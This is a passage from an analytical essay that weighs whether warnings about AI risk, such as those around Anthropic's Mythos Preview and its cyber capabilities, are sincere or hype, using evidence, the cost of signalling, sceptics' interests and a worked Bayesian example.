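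The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Glasswing, and much more searching would find more flaws even if the model were no better than its predecessors. Epoch AI could not separate the effect of more searching from that of a better model.

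The code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is only one project, and its code is unusually well checked. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

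The British government's AI Security Institute, which had access to the model, also found a real improvement. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute called the model "a step up" from earlier ones, particularly in simulated attacks that take many steps. But it could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported.

Mythos Preview is a poor example of criti-hype. Anthropic was right about the model's ability to exploit flaws, which is the more direct danger, but overstated what the evidence could show about its ability to find them. The publicity was useful to Anthropic, but even without it, the company would have had the same reason to restrict the model.

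### What it costs to give a warning

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker loses something by making it. By that standard, the statement *Pacing the Frontier* is fairly weak evidence. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it in July 2026, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, but signing did not oblige anyone to slow down.

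In September Amodei went further and asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported that month. The lawsuit shows that such calls carry some legal risk. The calls may also have a selfish motive, because companies that all agree to slow down can spend less on competing.

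Resignations are harder to explain as advertising. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Someone who resigns gives up a salary and may damage their career, and Coxon's accusation was not good publicity for Anthropic. Resigning can also bring attention, so it doesn't prove sincerity, but it is much better evidence of it than a signature.

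### What sceptics stand to gain

Sceptics have interests too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that AGI was achievable while Altman believed OpenAI was close to declaring it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by OODA Loop. Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost money and access to technology if OpenAI had declared AGI. Nadella may have held the same view without the contract, but it suited Microsoft's interests as much as Altman's optimism suited OpenAI's.

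Yann LeCun's new company is developing an alternative to language models, and investors have more reason to back it if they share his doubts about them. The start-up AISLE, which reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, sells its own AI security tools. Marcus has a newsletter, a long-standing reputation as a critic and a preferred alternative to pure language models, and all three would suffer if he announced that scaling had worked.

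People who warn about AI also have audiences and reputations. After critics called the podcaster Rob Wiblin too alarmist about Mythos, he wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question. It would have been easier to defend his original video without admitting doubt.

Some people's interests lead them to be enthusiastic about one claim and sceptical about another. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, announced that AGI had arrived but dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Both positions suit a chip maker, though that doesn't make either of them false. A chip maker gains if customers think AI is extremely capable and loses if governments think it is out of control.

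### Why a motive does not settle the matter

A motive affects how much anyone can learn from a statement. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is a major advance in hacking. Its developer would announce a major advance 90% of the time if there were one, and 60% of the time if there weren't, because the publicity is valuable either way. After the announcement, the reader's estimate should rise to:

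(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

The developer's motive makes the announcement weak evidence, but it is no reason to think the claim less likely than before. Suppose an independent laboratory tests the model with a method that detects a real advance 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 10% of the time. If it finds an advance, the estimated probability of a real advance rises from 39% to about 84%. The figures are invented, but they show why Epoch AI's benchmarks and the curl maintainers' experience were better evidence than speculation about Anthropic's reasons.

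Sincerity doesn't show that a claim is true either. Blake Lemoine lost his job over his claims about LaMDA and almost certainly believed them, but his sincerity did not make his evidence any stronger.
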